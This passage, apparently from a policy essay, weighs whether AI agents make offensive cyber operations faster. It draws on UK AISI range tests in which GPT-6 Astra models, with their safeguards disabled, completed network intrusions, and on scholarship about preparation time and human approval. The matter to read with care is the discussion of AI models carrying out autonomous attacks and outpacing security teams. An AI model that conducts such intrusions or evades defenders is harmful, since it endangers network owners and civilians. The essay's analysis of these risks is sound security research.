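| Zero Energy | Automated protection; nobody responding | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs | Median 42.6 hours |
| Zero Energy | Automated protection; nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 | Median 15.4 hours |

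Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no person or AI agent responded to the attack, and that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and an important Windows security feature. A mistake in the network's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI says a real attacker would have to get in first, then "avoid or outpace" any security team (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

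A model might have difficulty outpacing a security team at the speeds AISI measured. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. If defenders noticed the median attack after an hour, they would have more than 14 hours to stop it, enough for dozens of 15-minute decisions. Noticing the attack would be harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the tests were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. The tests included no security team, so they are also no evidence that one would catch a model.

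The attacker would also have time for some human approval. One 15-minute decision would add 1.6% to the total time of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run, and six would make up about 9% of the total. These shares may grow as agents get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time. Two more improvements of that size would bring the median down to about two hours, and a single approval would then take up 11% of the total.

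The results partly support Hensley. The models had to do their own research and build some of their own tools, and they did this in hours, at a median cost of $168 a run for GPT-6.2 Astra. If comparable work once took human teams months, that is an enormous change. But the work still took hours, and the models had only one narrow goal, on a small network with no real users.

### The case that cyber operations are slow

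Some scholars of cyber conflict think the tempo claim is altogether wrong about offensive operations. A command may reach its target in milliseconds, but only after people have spent months gaining access, studying the system and making sure the attack will work.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer argues that attackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another. They depend on systems that somebody else designed and owns, and usually fail if the owner discovers them. To cause a powerful effect, they must study the target closely, which takes time. If they hurry, they are more likely to make a mistake, reach the wrong systems or reveal themselves.

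His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine. The December 2015 attack on the power supply was slow and had a limited effect. Hackers spent months inside the power companies' networks before cutting off electricity to about 225,000 customers, and the companies restored it within hours. NotPetya, in 2017, spread very quickly and did great damage, but the attackers gave up control over it, and it reached far outside Ukraine.

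Max Smeets argues in *No Shortcuts* (2022) that to carry out such operations a state needs skilled people, knowledge of exploitable weaknesses, tools, technical infrastructure and an organisation that can combine them. Building these takes years, and buying one does not supply the rest. A state could therefore create a cyber command long before that command would be useful in a war.

Keeping up the pace is also a problem. Just Security reports Jon Bateman's finding that Russia soon exhausted the resources it had prepared for Ukraine. Suppose a force has ten teams and each needs 60 days to prepare an operation, so that together they prepare five a month. With ten prepared operations in reserve, the force could launch ten a month for two months, but would then fall back to five. Saving 15 minutes on each approval would not noticeably raise that rate.

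### How far agents have weakened this case

The argument is weakest where preparation consists of technical work that software can now do. By September 2026, agents could complete some multi-stage operations in tests with realistic constraints. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra on one such test, CyScenarioBench. Neither model solved any of the hardest problems in another of Irregular's tests, which uses real software and hardware. Dotterrer and colleagues cite an earlier CyScenarioBench score of zero by GPT-5.2 Codex, and in the spring and summer of 2026 it was still reasonable to doubt that agents could manage a complex operation.

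If agents cut preparation from 60 days to 15, the ten teams could launch 20 operations a month instead of five. This would largely solve the shortage that Bateman describes. It would also weaken one of Smeets's barriers, since a state with few experts could rent or copy some of the skills it lacks. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects openly available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

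Preparation also involves waiting, though. Suppose a 90-day operation consists of 30 days of technical work (research, tool-building and movement through the network) and 60 days of waiting for useful information or the right moment to act. If agents do the technical work ten times faster, the operation still takes 63 days. A 15-minute approval would take up less than 0.02% of that time.

Agents could also shorten part of the waiting. Just Security describes small AI models that an attacker leaves on a compromised computer, where they could sort files and send back only the most valuable. They could identify an important document sooner than an analyst searching through a large collection of stolen files. But they couldn't make an official write the document earlier, or bring forward a military offensive that the cyberattack is meant to support.

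Reliability is the part of the case that agents have weakened least, or perhaps just the part with the least evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is impressive, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Its runs also took place on a range where alerts had no consequences. Dotterrer and colleagues note that real attackers often have only one chance at a particular step because defenders are watching. They know of no test that measures how well an agent judges the risk that the victim will identify the attacker, or decides when to expose a valuable tool.

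Maschmeyer's trade-off also applies to human approval. A person who can stop an operation provides some of the control over it, so removing that person gains speed but loses control. Agents could ease the trade-off by working faster and making fewer mistakes, but tests so far provide much more evidence about their speed than about their mistakes.

Faster preparation would also put pressure on commanders by increasing the number of decisions they have to make. If a force could launch 1,000 operations a month, and each needed six approvals of 15 minutes, the approvals would take 1,500 hours, or the full-time work of nine or ten officers. A proper assessment of the danger to civilians might take eight hours for each operation, which would add 8,000 hours, or the work of 50 more officers. None of these decisions would have to be made at machine speed, but a command short of lawyers and analysts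 would be tempted to leave them to software.
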